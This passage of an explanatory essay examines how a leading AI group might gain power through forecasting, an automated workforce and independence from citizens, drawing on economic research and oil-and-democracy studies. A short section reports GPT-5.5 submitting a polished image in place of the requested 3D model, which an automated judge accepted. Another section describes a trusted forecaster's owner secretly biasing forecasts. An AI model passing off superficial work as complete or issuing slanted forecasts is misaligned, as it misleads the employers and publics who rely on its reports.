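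Other predictions fail because nobody has recorded the relevant facts. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict outcomes such as school grades and evictions when children were 15. They had nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each of more than 4,000 American families, collected between the child's birth and ninth birthday. They were also given the outcomes for some families and had to predict the rest.

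The best entries explained only about a fifth of the variation in grades and in families' material hardship, and about a twentieth of the variation in the other outcomes. They did only slightly better than a simple formula that used four facts about each family. The teams had far weaker AI than exists today and data on only about 2,000 families. Still, even a much better model could not predict from a survey taken when a child was nine that a parent would fall ill when the child was 12.

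The leading group might have data that Salganik's teams lacked. A company whose assistant reads millions of people's email and calendars would know about illnesses, quarrels and job offers as they happened. Better data could give it a larger advantage than better reasoning, and rivals with an equally capable model but without the data could not match it.

### Forecasts that change what happens

People react to forecasts. Suppose a state has a 60 per cent chance of attacking its neighbour if nobody expects it, and each 10 points of probability in a published forecast prompts enough preparation to cut that chance by 5 points. If *q* is the published forecast, the chance of an attack is 0.6 − 0.5*q*. A forecast of 60 per cent would reduce the chance to 30 per cent and so be wrong. Only a forecast of 40 per cent would still be correct after publication.

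Some events allow more than one correct forecast. Suppose a bank normally has a 5 per cent chance of failing. If a trusted forecaster puts the chance above 20 per cent, customers will withdraw their money and the chance will rise to 90 per cent. Forecasts of 5 and 90 per cent would therefore both be correct. By choosing the higher one, the forecaster can make the bank much more likely to fail and still be well calibrated.

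A forecaster with enough influence might also make its own predictions come true. Harford cites the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who argues that you can be sure where someone will be tomorrow only if you force them to be there. For example, police could always be right about where a protester will be if they arrested the protester and held them there, but this accuracy wouldn't show that they forecast well.

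### Opponents who toss coins

An opponent can also choose to be unpredictable. In the game of matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. The predictor wins $1 if the coins match and loses $1 if they differ. If the opponent shows heads with probability *q*, the best the predictor can do is always guess the likelier side, which earns on average

2 × (the larger of q and 1 − q) − 1

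dollars per game. Against someone who shows heads 60 per cent of the time, that is 20 cents. Against someone who tosses the coin, it is nothing, however intelligent the predictor. People are bad at inventing random sequences, because they switch sides too often, but anyone can toss a coin.

Randomising has a bigger downside when the options aren't equally good. Suppose a commander sends supplies by one of two roads. Ten lorries can get through on the good road and only five on the bad one, and an ambush on the chosen road stops them all. If an enemy can predict the choice, no lorries will arrive. A commander who rolls a die and takes the good road one time in three will get 3.3 lorries through on average, wherever the enemy waits. Perfect forecasting can't lower that average. But an enemy with enough soldiers to block both roads can stop every lorry without forecasting.

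This defence also requires the result of the die roll to stay secret, because a hacker who can read the commander's orders doesn't need to predict them. Few governments would decide at random whether to sign a treaty or start a war, so a good forecaster would still have many government decisions to predict.

### Choosing a strategy

Most of this evidence concerns questions with clear answers that arrive within months. But better prediction may matter most to a leading group when it is choosing what to build or whom to ally with, or anticipating how a rival will respond. One such decision may be worth more than thousands of bets. If a company must choose between two chip designs and the right one is worth $10 billion more, raising its chance of choosing correctly from 60 to 70 per cent is worth $1 billion on average. Unlike a trader, the company can make this gain without finding anyone to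 bet against or moving a market price.

This is a good argument, but it also implies that better forecasts are worth the most to companies that can make large investments. The forecast is worth $1 billion only to a company that can afford to build the chips, while the same 10 points might be worth $100 to a bakery choosing between two ovens.

There is much less evidence that AI can do this. A strategist needs conditional forecasts, which give the chance of something happening if something else happens first. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested these about a year ago and found AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Researchers he spoke to thought AI had improved but was still worse than the best human forecasters.

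Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose recessions often follow an opposition election win. The opposition may win because the economy is already failing, in which case voting for it doesn't cause the recession. To test whether the win causes the recession, a forecaster could estimate the outcome for every combination of the other relevant facts. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, which would be too many for a human team to work through, but not for an AI. One company already does something like this, though nobody has published a study of how well it works.

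History happens only once, so it is hard to measure what a decision caused. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and play it again many times to measure the decision's effect. Models can then be scored, though one that does well in Freeciv may still do badly with real governments.

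Games offer some evidence that AI can anticipate rivals. In 2022 Meta's AI system Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate alliances and often break them. It predicted what the others would do, wrote messages to them, and finished in the top 10 per cent of players who played more than one game. But Diplomacy has fixed rules and a small, fixed map.

Forecasters have a poor record on AI, which may be the subject the leading group most needs to understand. Alexander notes that both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of hard mathematical questions, by the end of the year, and AI solved one within months. One such surprise proves little, since events with a 5 per cent chance should happen one time in 20,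 but repeated errors in the same direction suggest bad calibration.

The leading group would also struggle to know whether its own AI was a good strategist. Suppose human advisers choose correctly 60 per cent of the time and the AI 70 per cent. The AI would have to make nearly 100 comparable decisions before its record was two standard errors better than the humans'. A president may make only a handful of major strategic decisions. The group might therefore trust a persuasive but mistaken AI, with disastrous results, or ignore an excellent one.

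Accurate forecasts may also change less than the people who have them hope. In late 2021 American intelligence agencies correctly predicted that Russia would invade Ukraine, and their government told its allies and then the public. The warning gave Western governments time to send weapons and prepare sanctions, but it didn't stop the invasion. Many of the same analysts then wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days.

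Leaders often need more than a bare probability. De Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, argues in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that decision-makers need to know why something is likely and what would make it more or less likely. AI could help by examining hundreds of alternatives, which would take human teams too much time and money.

### Secret forecasts and shared ones

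DeepMind published the code and parameters of its hurricane model in August 2026, so a weather service in a poor country can run the same model as one in a rich country. This may help more people get out of a storm's path, but it gives DeepMind no power over them. If the company had kept the model secret, it might have profited by betting on insurers' shares or natural gas before a storm, but it would have had trouble persuading anyone to evacuate.

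Keeping a forecaster secret preserves its owner's advantage for longer but limits how the owner can use it. The owner can trade and plan, though other people may learn something from each move. The owner can't calm a panic or rally allies without revealing what the forecaster expects, and outsiders can't help find its mistakes. A forecast that only one person sees is also useless if that person doesn't believe it. Stalin received many secret warnings that Germany would invade in 1941 and dismissed them, partly because he suspected a British trick.

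The owner of a widely trusted forecaster has a different kind of power, because it can bias a few important forecasts. Suppose it publishes thousands of forecasts a year, all honest except for 20 important ones that it moves by 10 percentage points. Even a critic who knew which 20 to check each year would need about 100 of them, or five years of results, to detect the bias from the results alone. In Hadshar's fictional example, a company called Apex AI uses just one false forecast from its economic models to scare a council out of blocking a merger.

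Competition is the best protection against this. Anyone can ask FutureSearch and its rivals the same question, and a forecast of 40 per cent would stand out if three other systems gave 10 per cent. When several systems perform about equally well, the owner of one also gains little by threatening to cut off its customers. Both protections would disappear if one group's forecaster became much better than the rest, because nobody could tell whether an unusual answer was dishonest or more accurate, and customers would have no equally good alternative.

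Forethought describes a future where anyone can get superforecaster-quality advice on demand, but warns that access to the best systems will probably be unequal. A powerful few might keep good information for themselves and leave everyone else confused. As with trading, the leading group could keep its newest model for itself while selling an older one.

Selling forecasts would also let the group see what its customers were asking. A government that asks how its neighbour would respond to a blockade has revealed that it is considering one. The government could keep its questions private by running an open-weight forecaster on its own computers, though the answers might be slightly worse.

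## Who gains when AI does the work

Even someone with perfect forecasts needs people or machines to act on them. An automated workforce is a large number of AI agents doing work that an employer would otherwise pay people to do. Most of today's agents can only do what a person could do at a computer, so they can't replace builders, nurses or soldiers until robots improve.

AI helps an accountant when it points out errors in her spreadsheets. It replaces one of her tasks when it prepares every tax return, leaving her more time for clients. It replaces her entirely when her clients are happy to deal with the AI instead. In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, "labour-replacing AI" means systems that do most paid tasks better, faster or more cheaply than people, so that human work loses most of its market value.

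### Turning chips into workers

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* converts computing power into workers by counting tokens, the words and pieces of words that language models process and produce. In autumn 2025 OpenAI was running its models on the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI estimated that these chips produced around 19 trillion tokens a day.

People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, OpenAI's chips would be equivalent to about 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour. Measured by tokens per task, the chips were equivalent to only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated 7 million, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. These estimates apply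 only to tasks that the AI can already do.

OpenAI probably has far more chips now than the earlier calculation assumed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that it had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, after quadrupling its stock two years running. Quadrupling again in 2026 would bring it to 6.8 million by the end of the year. The earlier calculation assumed 1.1 million, with 44 per cent of them running models rather than training them. With the same split and the same computing per hour of work, 6.8 million would raise the estimate from 7 million workers to about 43 million, a little over 1 per cent of the world's workforce. A project with 130,000 workers, like the Manhattan Project, would need 0.3 per cent of that capacity, although many of the people who worked on the bomb were builders and machine operators.

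Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimated in October 2026 that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier agents at once. If each agent worked at a human pace for all 168 hours of the week, together they would do the work of 140 to 720 million people working 40-hour weeks. One company might run a tenth of these agents, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025.

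Milkweed's much lower estimate, in *Compute as People*, was that the world had only enough chips to replace about 1 per cent of its knowledge workers, even if AI could do every office task. Nobody knows how many tokens an hour of ordinary office work takes, and the answer could easily change any of these figures tenfold.

AI workers also have to be cheap enough to be worth using. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $40 per million tokens the model writes. If the model writes 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do what a person does in an hour, that work costs $4 to $40, plus a charge for the tokens it reads. Epoch AI assumes a software engineer costs $50 to $100 an hour. GPT-5 cost $10 per million tokens in 2025, so the best models have become more expensive. But the price of a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, so work that costs $40 today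 might cost $3 next year.

### Can an agent finish the job?

The Remote Labor Index tests whether agents can complete paid freelance projects from start to finish. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 240 real projects in 23 fields, such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000. Human judges compare the AI's work with a professional's, and the "automation rate" is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well.

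The best rate was 2.5 per cent in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5 less than eight months later. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent in November 2026, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21 per cent. Longer projects were no harder for the models the Center tested. They could finish in minutes some jobs that take people hours, but they failed at some jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music.

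Employers may find it hard to tell whether AI's work is good. When asked to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. An automated judge accepted nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as human judges did. A company that used AI to check AI's work could therefore badly overestimate how much of its work it had automated.

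Failed attempts also cost money. The Center allowed Claude Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If Fable 5.2 spent that much each time, an acceptable result would cost about $363 on average (150 ÷ 0.413). That is less than the mean project value of about $580 but more than the median, which Scale AI gives as $200.

Even a perfect score would not mean that agents could replace whole professions. The projects are self-contained and come with clear instructions, as *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out. An employee also has to notice what needs doing and remember what went wrong last year. In November, Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee, according to its *Our latest work*.

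### When machines hold wages down and when they raise them

If AI can do everything a worker does, its price sets a ceiling on the worker's wage. An employer who can get an hour of equally good work from AI for $10 won't pay a person $50. If the AI's price falls thirteenfold over the next year, the ceiling drops to 77 cents an hour.

If some of the work still needs a person, whether workers gain depends on how much demand grows. Suppose each court case takes a lawyer eight hours of research and two hours in court, and AI takes over the research at almost no cost. Each lawyer can now handle up to five times as many cases, since each case still takes two hours in court. If lower fees attract ten times as many clients, lawyers' time in court becomes scarce and they earn more. If the number of clients only doubles, there is enough work for only two lawyers in five.

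Economists describe how easily capital can replace labour with a number called the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. A common formula for total output is

Y = [aK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

*K* is capital, including AI, *L* is labour, and *a* sets how much capital contributes. The labour share is the part of income paid to people for their work. Suppose *K* and *L* both start at 1 and *a* is 0.4, so the labour share is 60 per cent. The table shows what happens if capital grows a hundredfold while the number of workers stays the same.

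| σ | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 times | 2.7 times | 99% |
| 1 | 6.3 times | 6.3 times | 60% |
| 2 | 21 times | 4.6 times | 13% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 41 times | unchanged | 1.5% |

When *σ* is low, a shortage of workers limits output, and nearly all income goes to workers. When *σ* is 2, wages more than quadruple even though workers' share of income collapses. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) reaches similar conclusions with a more detailed model, in which more AI lowers workers' share only if *σ* is above 1. In one example, 10 per cent more AI raises wages by 0.35 per cent and lowers workers' share by 1 per cent.

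The table assumes that AI adds to the stock of capital without taking over new tasks. If AI does take over new tasks, wages can fall. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, describes a race between automation, which lowers wages, and investment in equipment that makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, simulated that race. If AI learns every task within 20 years, wages grow slightly at first, then collapse before AI has learned the last tasks, because so many workers are competing for the work that remains. Afterwards the economy grows by 18 per cent a year, and a person earns only what it would cost to have a machine do the same work. If automation comes in a burst and then slows down, wages fall but later recover as investment catches up.

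Economists disagree about which case fits the past. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that the American labour share fell from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019, but estimates that further automation would raise average wages. The economist Brent Neiman and his colleagues found that labour shares around the world fell most where computing equipment became cheapest, which suggests that machines were replacing workers. But Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. All this evidence concerns machines that needed people to run them, so we can learn little from it about AI that could run the machines too.

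### If capital takes everything

Trammell and Patel consider what would happen if robots and AI could do all work. Capital, which has historically received 20 to 40 per cent of income in rich countries, would then receive nearly all of it, and incomes would become about as unequal as wealth. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The highest figure on record for a country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

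The gap could keep growing, because rich people tend to save more and earn higher returns. Private companies, which small investors can rarely buy into, now hold 19 per cent of American corporate capital, up from 8 per cent in 2000. If two families started with equal wealth, and one's grew by 20 per cent a year and the other's by 15, the first would be about eight times as rich as the second after 50 years.

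*Dos Capital*, a reply by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists assumptions behind this forecast that Trammell and Patel leave unstated. The forecast requires that people keep owning the capital and making sensible decisions about it, and that the law protect property however large the fortunes become. If a government seized the robots, the family would lose its lead immediately. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, also asks how fast the equipment wears out. If $100 of computers brings in $40 a year but loses $30 in value, the owner has earned only $10.

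People might also keep a large share of income by selling things that customers want from a human being, such as live music. Trammell illustrates this in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) with a consumer whose satisfaction is

10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Here *K* is the amount of machine-made goods and *L* is the amount of human performance. Machines can provide ten times as much satisfaction as people, but each extra machine-made good adds less than the last. With *L* fixed at 1, people receive 12 per cent of spending when *K* is 2, 52 per cent when *K* is 5, and 99 per cent when *K* is 10.

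Trammell nevertheless expects the labour share to fall towards zero. Some machine-made goods stay valuable however many there are, because their buyers want more than their rivals have. If a country doubles its drones, its neighbour will want twice as many too. People also have limited time, so going to a concert means giving up an evening of machine-made entertainment that might be far better. The arts, entertainment and recreation sector currently makes up only 1.1 per cent of the American economy.

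### Who keeps the saving

A fall in the labour share would benefit landlords and pension funds as well as the leading group. If, for example, a person charges $50 for an hour's work and AI can do the same work with $3 of computing, each automated hour saves $47, and competition determines how much of that the leading group keeps.

| Situation | Price | Customer keeps | Developer keeps | Chip owners keep |
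|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | $50 | $0 | $47 | $0 |
| One leader, with a slightly worse free model available | $13 | $37 | $10 | $0 |
| Several equally good developers | $3 | $47 | $0 | $0 |
| Several equally good developers, but too few chips | $30 | $20 | $0 | $27 |

The free model in the table also uses $3 of computing, but correcting its work costs another $10. The leader can charge only for that $10 difference. If there aren't enough chips, customers bid up the price of computing, and the extra money goes to chip owners. With many customers and few chips, the owners could collect almost all of the $47.

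In late 2026 several AI developers are competing closely, open-weight models are about three months behind, and demand for chips exceeds supply. Customers already gain a lot. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI is worth $172 billion a year more to Americans than they pay for it. Chip and data-centre owners take much of what the developers earn. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, probably more than half its revenue. Its commitments to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, total $900.9 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026), or 11 years' revenue at the October rate.

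*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that the share of income going to AI software might soar when AI first replaces all human work, then shrink as compute and robots become the scarce inputs. If factories eventually make enough of both, energy and land might become the bottleneck. However, Trammell and Patel note that natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of world income today, and they expect that share to stay low for a long time.

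### What a monopoly would change

A group with the only AI workforce could make far more money than a superhuman trader. If it ran 43 million worker-equivalents for 2,000 hours a year, sold their work at $50 an hour and kept $47 of that, it would earn about $4 trillion a year, nearly 70 times the $60 billion it might make from trading. It couldn't sell all those hours at $50, because so many extra workers would push down the price of office work, but even a quarter of the total would be $1 trillion a year.

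Charging the highest possible price would give the group little leverage. A customer who pays $50 for AI work loses nothing when the group cuts off access, because people will do the same work for $50. To gain leverage, the group must charge less than human workers would. It could charge an ally $5 and threaten to raise the price to $50 if the ally disobeyed. Its leverage would also grow with time, since a company that dismissed its accountants ten years ago cannot quickly hire them back.

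The group could also keep its agents for itself and use them to compete with its former customers. If it could write better software than every software company, it might earn more by selling that software than by renting out the agents. Competing would be harder in industries that need factories, mines or licences, because the group would have to acquire those first.

### Revenue so far

AI companies are still small compared with the world economy. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites an estimate that the whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year, less than 0.2 per cent of world output. It calculates that if revenue tripled every year, it would equal today's world economy in about six years. The paper doesn't treat this as a reasonable forecast, but growth must either slow before then or transform the economy.

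AI revenue growth may already be slowing. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about $105 billion in August to $131 billion by the autumn, a pace that would slightly more than double it in a year. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put OpenAI's figure at $50 billion in October. It was no higher at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), and the company's quarterly results were nearly 20 per cent below its own projections. Anthropic kept growing over the same months, so OpenAI's difficulties may reflect how easily customers can switch rather than a lack of demand for AI.

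### The workers whom nobody hired

The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its pre-pandemic rate, according to a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that Irwin and Brown (2026) describe in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Employers have mostly reduced hiring rather than laid people off. The researchers think AI may be partly responsible, as may higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

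Young people's jobs provide better evidence that AI plays a part. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied records from America's largest payroll company. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 per cent relative to other young workers, even after adjusting for shocks to particular companies. Experienced workers' employment held steady. The falls among young workers were concentrated in occupations where AI replaces work rather than helping with it.

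A Census Bureau paper, *You're (not) Hired*, found a similar 12 per cent fall among young workers in the industries and states most exposed to AI over ten quarters. But hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when the model could do few jobs reliably. That timing fits the rise in interest rates earlier that year at least as well as it fits AI, unless employers stopped hiring because they expected AI to improve.

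Other studies reach different conclusions. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, used records of what people ask Claude to do. They found slower wage growth in the most exposed occupations, especially among the lowest paid, but no detectable change in employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had found instead that employers adjusted staff numbers far more than pay. SmarterArticles' *Mass AI Job Losses Have Not Arrived* (2026) cites an estimate by *The Economist* that AI has created about a million American jobs since mid-2023 and caused 200,000 layoffs. That comparison leaves out people who were never hired.

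Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) covers white-collar industries that make up more than 40 per cent of the American economy. Employment in these industries peaked in November 2022 and has since fallen by 1.9 per cent, while their output has grown. An automated workforce would have the same effect on a larger scale, but better software of any kind could also have caused this change.

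### The case for slow adoption

Kapoor and Narayanan, the computer scientists who expect AI to stay near human level at geopolitical forecasting, also expect the economy to take decades to absorb AI. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between inventing a better model, turning it into products, and organisations changing their habits. American factories took about 40 years to benefit much from electricity, because owners had to rearrange whole buildings and retrain their staff as well as replace the steam engine with an electric motor.

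Kapoor and Narayanan add that a capable model may still be unreliable, and that hospitals and courts are right to wait for evidence that it is safe. They also point out that 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. They expect people to spend more and more of their time specifying and supervising what AI does. If so, supervision would be the human task that limits output, and it would pay well.

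Stanford HAI reports that generative AI reached about 53 per cent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. That figure doesn't measure how much people use it. Developers' revenue is better evidence of that, because many business customers pay by the token. One in five American workers told Epoch AI that they now give AI tasks they once gave to a colleague or contractor. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that, until August 2025, the company's staff used less than 10 per cent of their tokens on its agent, Codex. Codex has since become the main AI tool in every department, including legal and recruiting. But an AI company's staff are the people most likely to adopt AI quickly.

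Companies might also need to reorganise less for future agents than factories did for electric motors. If an agent could join a video call, read a company's files and learn a job as a new employee does, the company could keep its existing routines. New companies could start with agents instead of staff and take customers from older ones that were slow to change.

Slow adoption limits what the leading group can earn from customers, but it could make the group stronger relative to everyone else. The group can put its own agents to work without waiting for hospitals or banks to trust them, while slow adopters fall further behind. The group would still face delays outside its own offices, since clinical trials take years and power stations need permits.

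### Taxing the machines or sharing them

Most rich countries raise much of their revenue by taxing pay, so automation would shrink the tax base just when more people needed help. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) recommend taxing the services people consume rather than the chips and robots that produce them, because taxing productive equipment slows growth. If AI systems later use much of the world's output for themselves, taxing human consumption will no longer raise enough. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, they compare taxing such systems to harvesting, because a government that takes more now leaves less to grow. The best rate therefore depends on how much people care about the future.

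Trammell and Patel prefer a steeply progressive tax on capital itself, which they consider almost the only way to stop inequality from growing without limit. But investors can avoid it by investing elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries. If one country raises its tax and the investor puts all new investment into the other, then at a 5 per cent return the second country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after roughly a decade. At the 100 per cent return that full automation might allow, this will take a year. Landowners can't move their land abroad, but a tax on natural resources can't raise more than the resources earn, currently about 5 per cent of income.

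The right tax also depends on who has kept the savings from using AI. If developers compete until they make almost no profit, a tax on their profits will raise almost nothing, and customers will pay most of a tax on tokens through higher prices. A tax on a monopolist's profits could raise trillions, but only if the government could still make the monopolist pay.

Instead of taxing the owners every year, governments could give everyone a share of the capital. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) classifies the main proposals for doing this. Sharing capital spreads income more reliably than control. People who own shares through an investment fund usually leave the voting to its managers, and anyone who buys Anthropic's public shares will have almost no say in the company. A state fund could hold large stakes on everyone's behalf, as Norway's does with its oil money,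 but officials would control those stakes. Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents, would rather use the gains from AI to pay for jobs in care, teaching and public services, so that people could still turn down a bad employer.

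## Political power without workers, soldiers or officials

People can refuse to work for a bad ruler, just as they can turn down a bad employer. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist politician, head of the German government. Kapp gave up after four days in which millions of workers went on strike, civil servants ignored his orders, and the central bank refused him money.

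AI might free rulers from this dependence. The argument has four steps:

1. Rulers need people to work, pay taxes, fight and administer the country.
2. People can withhold these things, so rulers share power and wealth with them.
3. AI and robots could do the work, bring in the revenue, fight and run the offices.
4. Rulers would then have less reason to share anything.

History partly supports the second step. Charles I governed England without Parliament for 11 years, then recalled it in 1640 because he needed money to fight the Scots. Britain extended the vote to nearly all men and most women over 30 in 1918, after years of war that had depended on their labour. In Qatar, however, foreigners make up nearly nine tenths of the population and do most of the work but have almost no political influence, because the government can send them home and hire others. Work gives people power over a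 ruler only if the ruler would struggle to replace them, and AI could make everyone easy to replace.

Governments might gradually lose interest in their citizens over decades, even while keeping their constitutions. A president, a general or a company executive might also use obedient machines to seize a state within days.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare AI that replaces workers to oil. A government with large oil revenues can pay its bills without a productive population, so it gains little by spending on schools or fair courts. They expect governments that rely on taxes from AI companies to be tempted to neglect them too.

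Suppose educating a child costs $150,000 and adds $600,000 to the child's lifetime earnings. Ignoring interest, a government that taxes earnings at 30 per cent collects an extra $180,000 and gains $30,000 overall. If competition from AI cuts the extra earnings to $100,000, the government collects only $30,000 and loses $120,000. It would no longer have a financial reason to pay for schools, though parents who vote could still make it do so.

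Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of Norway's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. If the share supplied by AI companies rose towards those oil figures, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun. In the original essay, also called *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago expected the outcome to be fixed within one to five years of AI becoming better and cheaper than people at most economic work. That would be very fast for countries where voters and courts still had power at the start.

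In January 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a broader process they called gradual disempowerment. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper. The companies that profit gain influence over laws and public opinion, and use that influence to grow richer. Each step can look sensible, and nobody has to plan the result. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), accounts of this process assume that AI progress continues without interruption. Voters losing their jobs would have a reason to interrupt it, and could do so while their votes still counted. But a country that slowed down might fall behind its rivals, which would make stopping less popular.

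Officials could also keep their titles while losing control. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) describes officials who still sign decisions while AI systems determine which ones they can carry out. Suppose only one company's AI system can calculate and pay disability benefits. The system makes the ministry more capable but also gives the company leverage. If the minister wants to raise benefits and the company says the change will take two years, the minister has to wait or make concessions.

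### Oil money and democracy

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 to test whether oil has the effect that Drago and Laine fear. Ross scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and compared the score with the country's fuel exports five years earlier, measured as a share of the economy. He adjusted for income, religion and past democracy scores. A country as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait, where fuel exports equalled about 45 per cent of output, lost about 1.5 points.

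Exports of food and other crops did not reduce democracy. The dependence argument predicts this, because farming employs many more people than oil does and brings governments less money. Oil did less harm to democracy in richer countries. In Ross's model, finding oil worth $10 billion a year lowers the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if the average income is $800, but by only 0.16 points if it is $8,000. Large discoveries had no discernible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

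Countries with oil might be autocratic for some other reason, such as their colonial history. Researchers can check this by comparing each country with itself as its oil income changes. When Ross used a method that does this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant, as he reported in a footnote. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, made the same kind of comparison with much longer records and found no sign that oil undermined democracy. In the published version (2011), they argued that lasting differences between countries had probably misled earlier researchers.

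Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that most of those records came from the wrong period. Haber and Menaldo's data started in 1800, but foreign companies kept most of the profit from poorer countries' oil until governments took control of the oil in the 1970s. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate, but after 1980 those without it did so more than twice as often.

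Even this later effect may be mostly limited to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, as Smith and Waldner argue in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*. Oil producers in Latin America became democracies, and so did Mexico and Indonesia after long authoritarian rule. *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, by O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, found no robust long-run effect of oil on three measures of democracy and civil rights. Oil money has probably helped some autocrats stay in power, but there is little evidence that it turns established democracies into dictatorships.

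If Andersen and Ross are right, AI revenue would make governments independent of their citizens only where governments could collect it. The United States and China can tax AI companies at home. A country that bought its AI from abroad would lose income tax as its workers lost their jobs, without gaining revenue comparable to an oil windfall. Its government might then be unable to afford to serve its citizens, even if it wanted to.

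Oil is also a weak test because it replaces only tax revenue. Norway's oil fund holds more than $300,000 for every citizen, and the country is still a healthy democracy. But Norway had honest officials and decades of democracy before it found oil, and it still needs Norwegians to staff ministries, serve in the army and pay taxes. Norway is good evidence that strong institutions can survive a windfall, but it doesn't show whether they would survive if the state no longer needed its citizens for anything.

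Autocrats with similar oil wealth have treated their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog think that rulers who fear a revolt provide public services to win support. Oman's sultan faced an armed rebellion when he took power. Drago and Laine reply that surveillance and cheap drones could make revolts hopeless. If so, automated force would do more harm than a change in tax revenue.

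### Pensioners

Retired people keep much of their political power without working. In most of the past 15 years, Britain has raised its state pension by the highest of inflation, wage growth and 2.5 per cent. In the 2020 American election, 76 per cent of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with 51 per cent of those aged 18 to 24. Even autocrats make some concessions. When Russia announced in 2018 that it would raise women's pension age from 55 to 63, people protested, and Vladimir Putin lowered the planned age to 60.

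But pensioners live among people whom the state does need. Workers pay for pensions partly because they expect to retire, and soldiers have parents who are or will be pensioners. If nobody worked, the money would have to come from the owners of AI, who would not expect to need a pension, though they could afford it more easily. If output grew tenfold, a tenth of it, shared equally, would give everyone today's average income. People with very little influence might therefore still live well, but their income would not be secure, because whoever paid it could stop.

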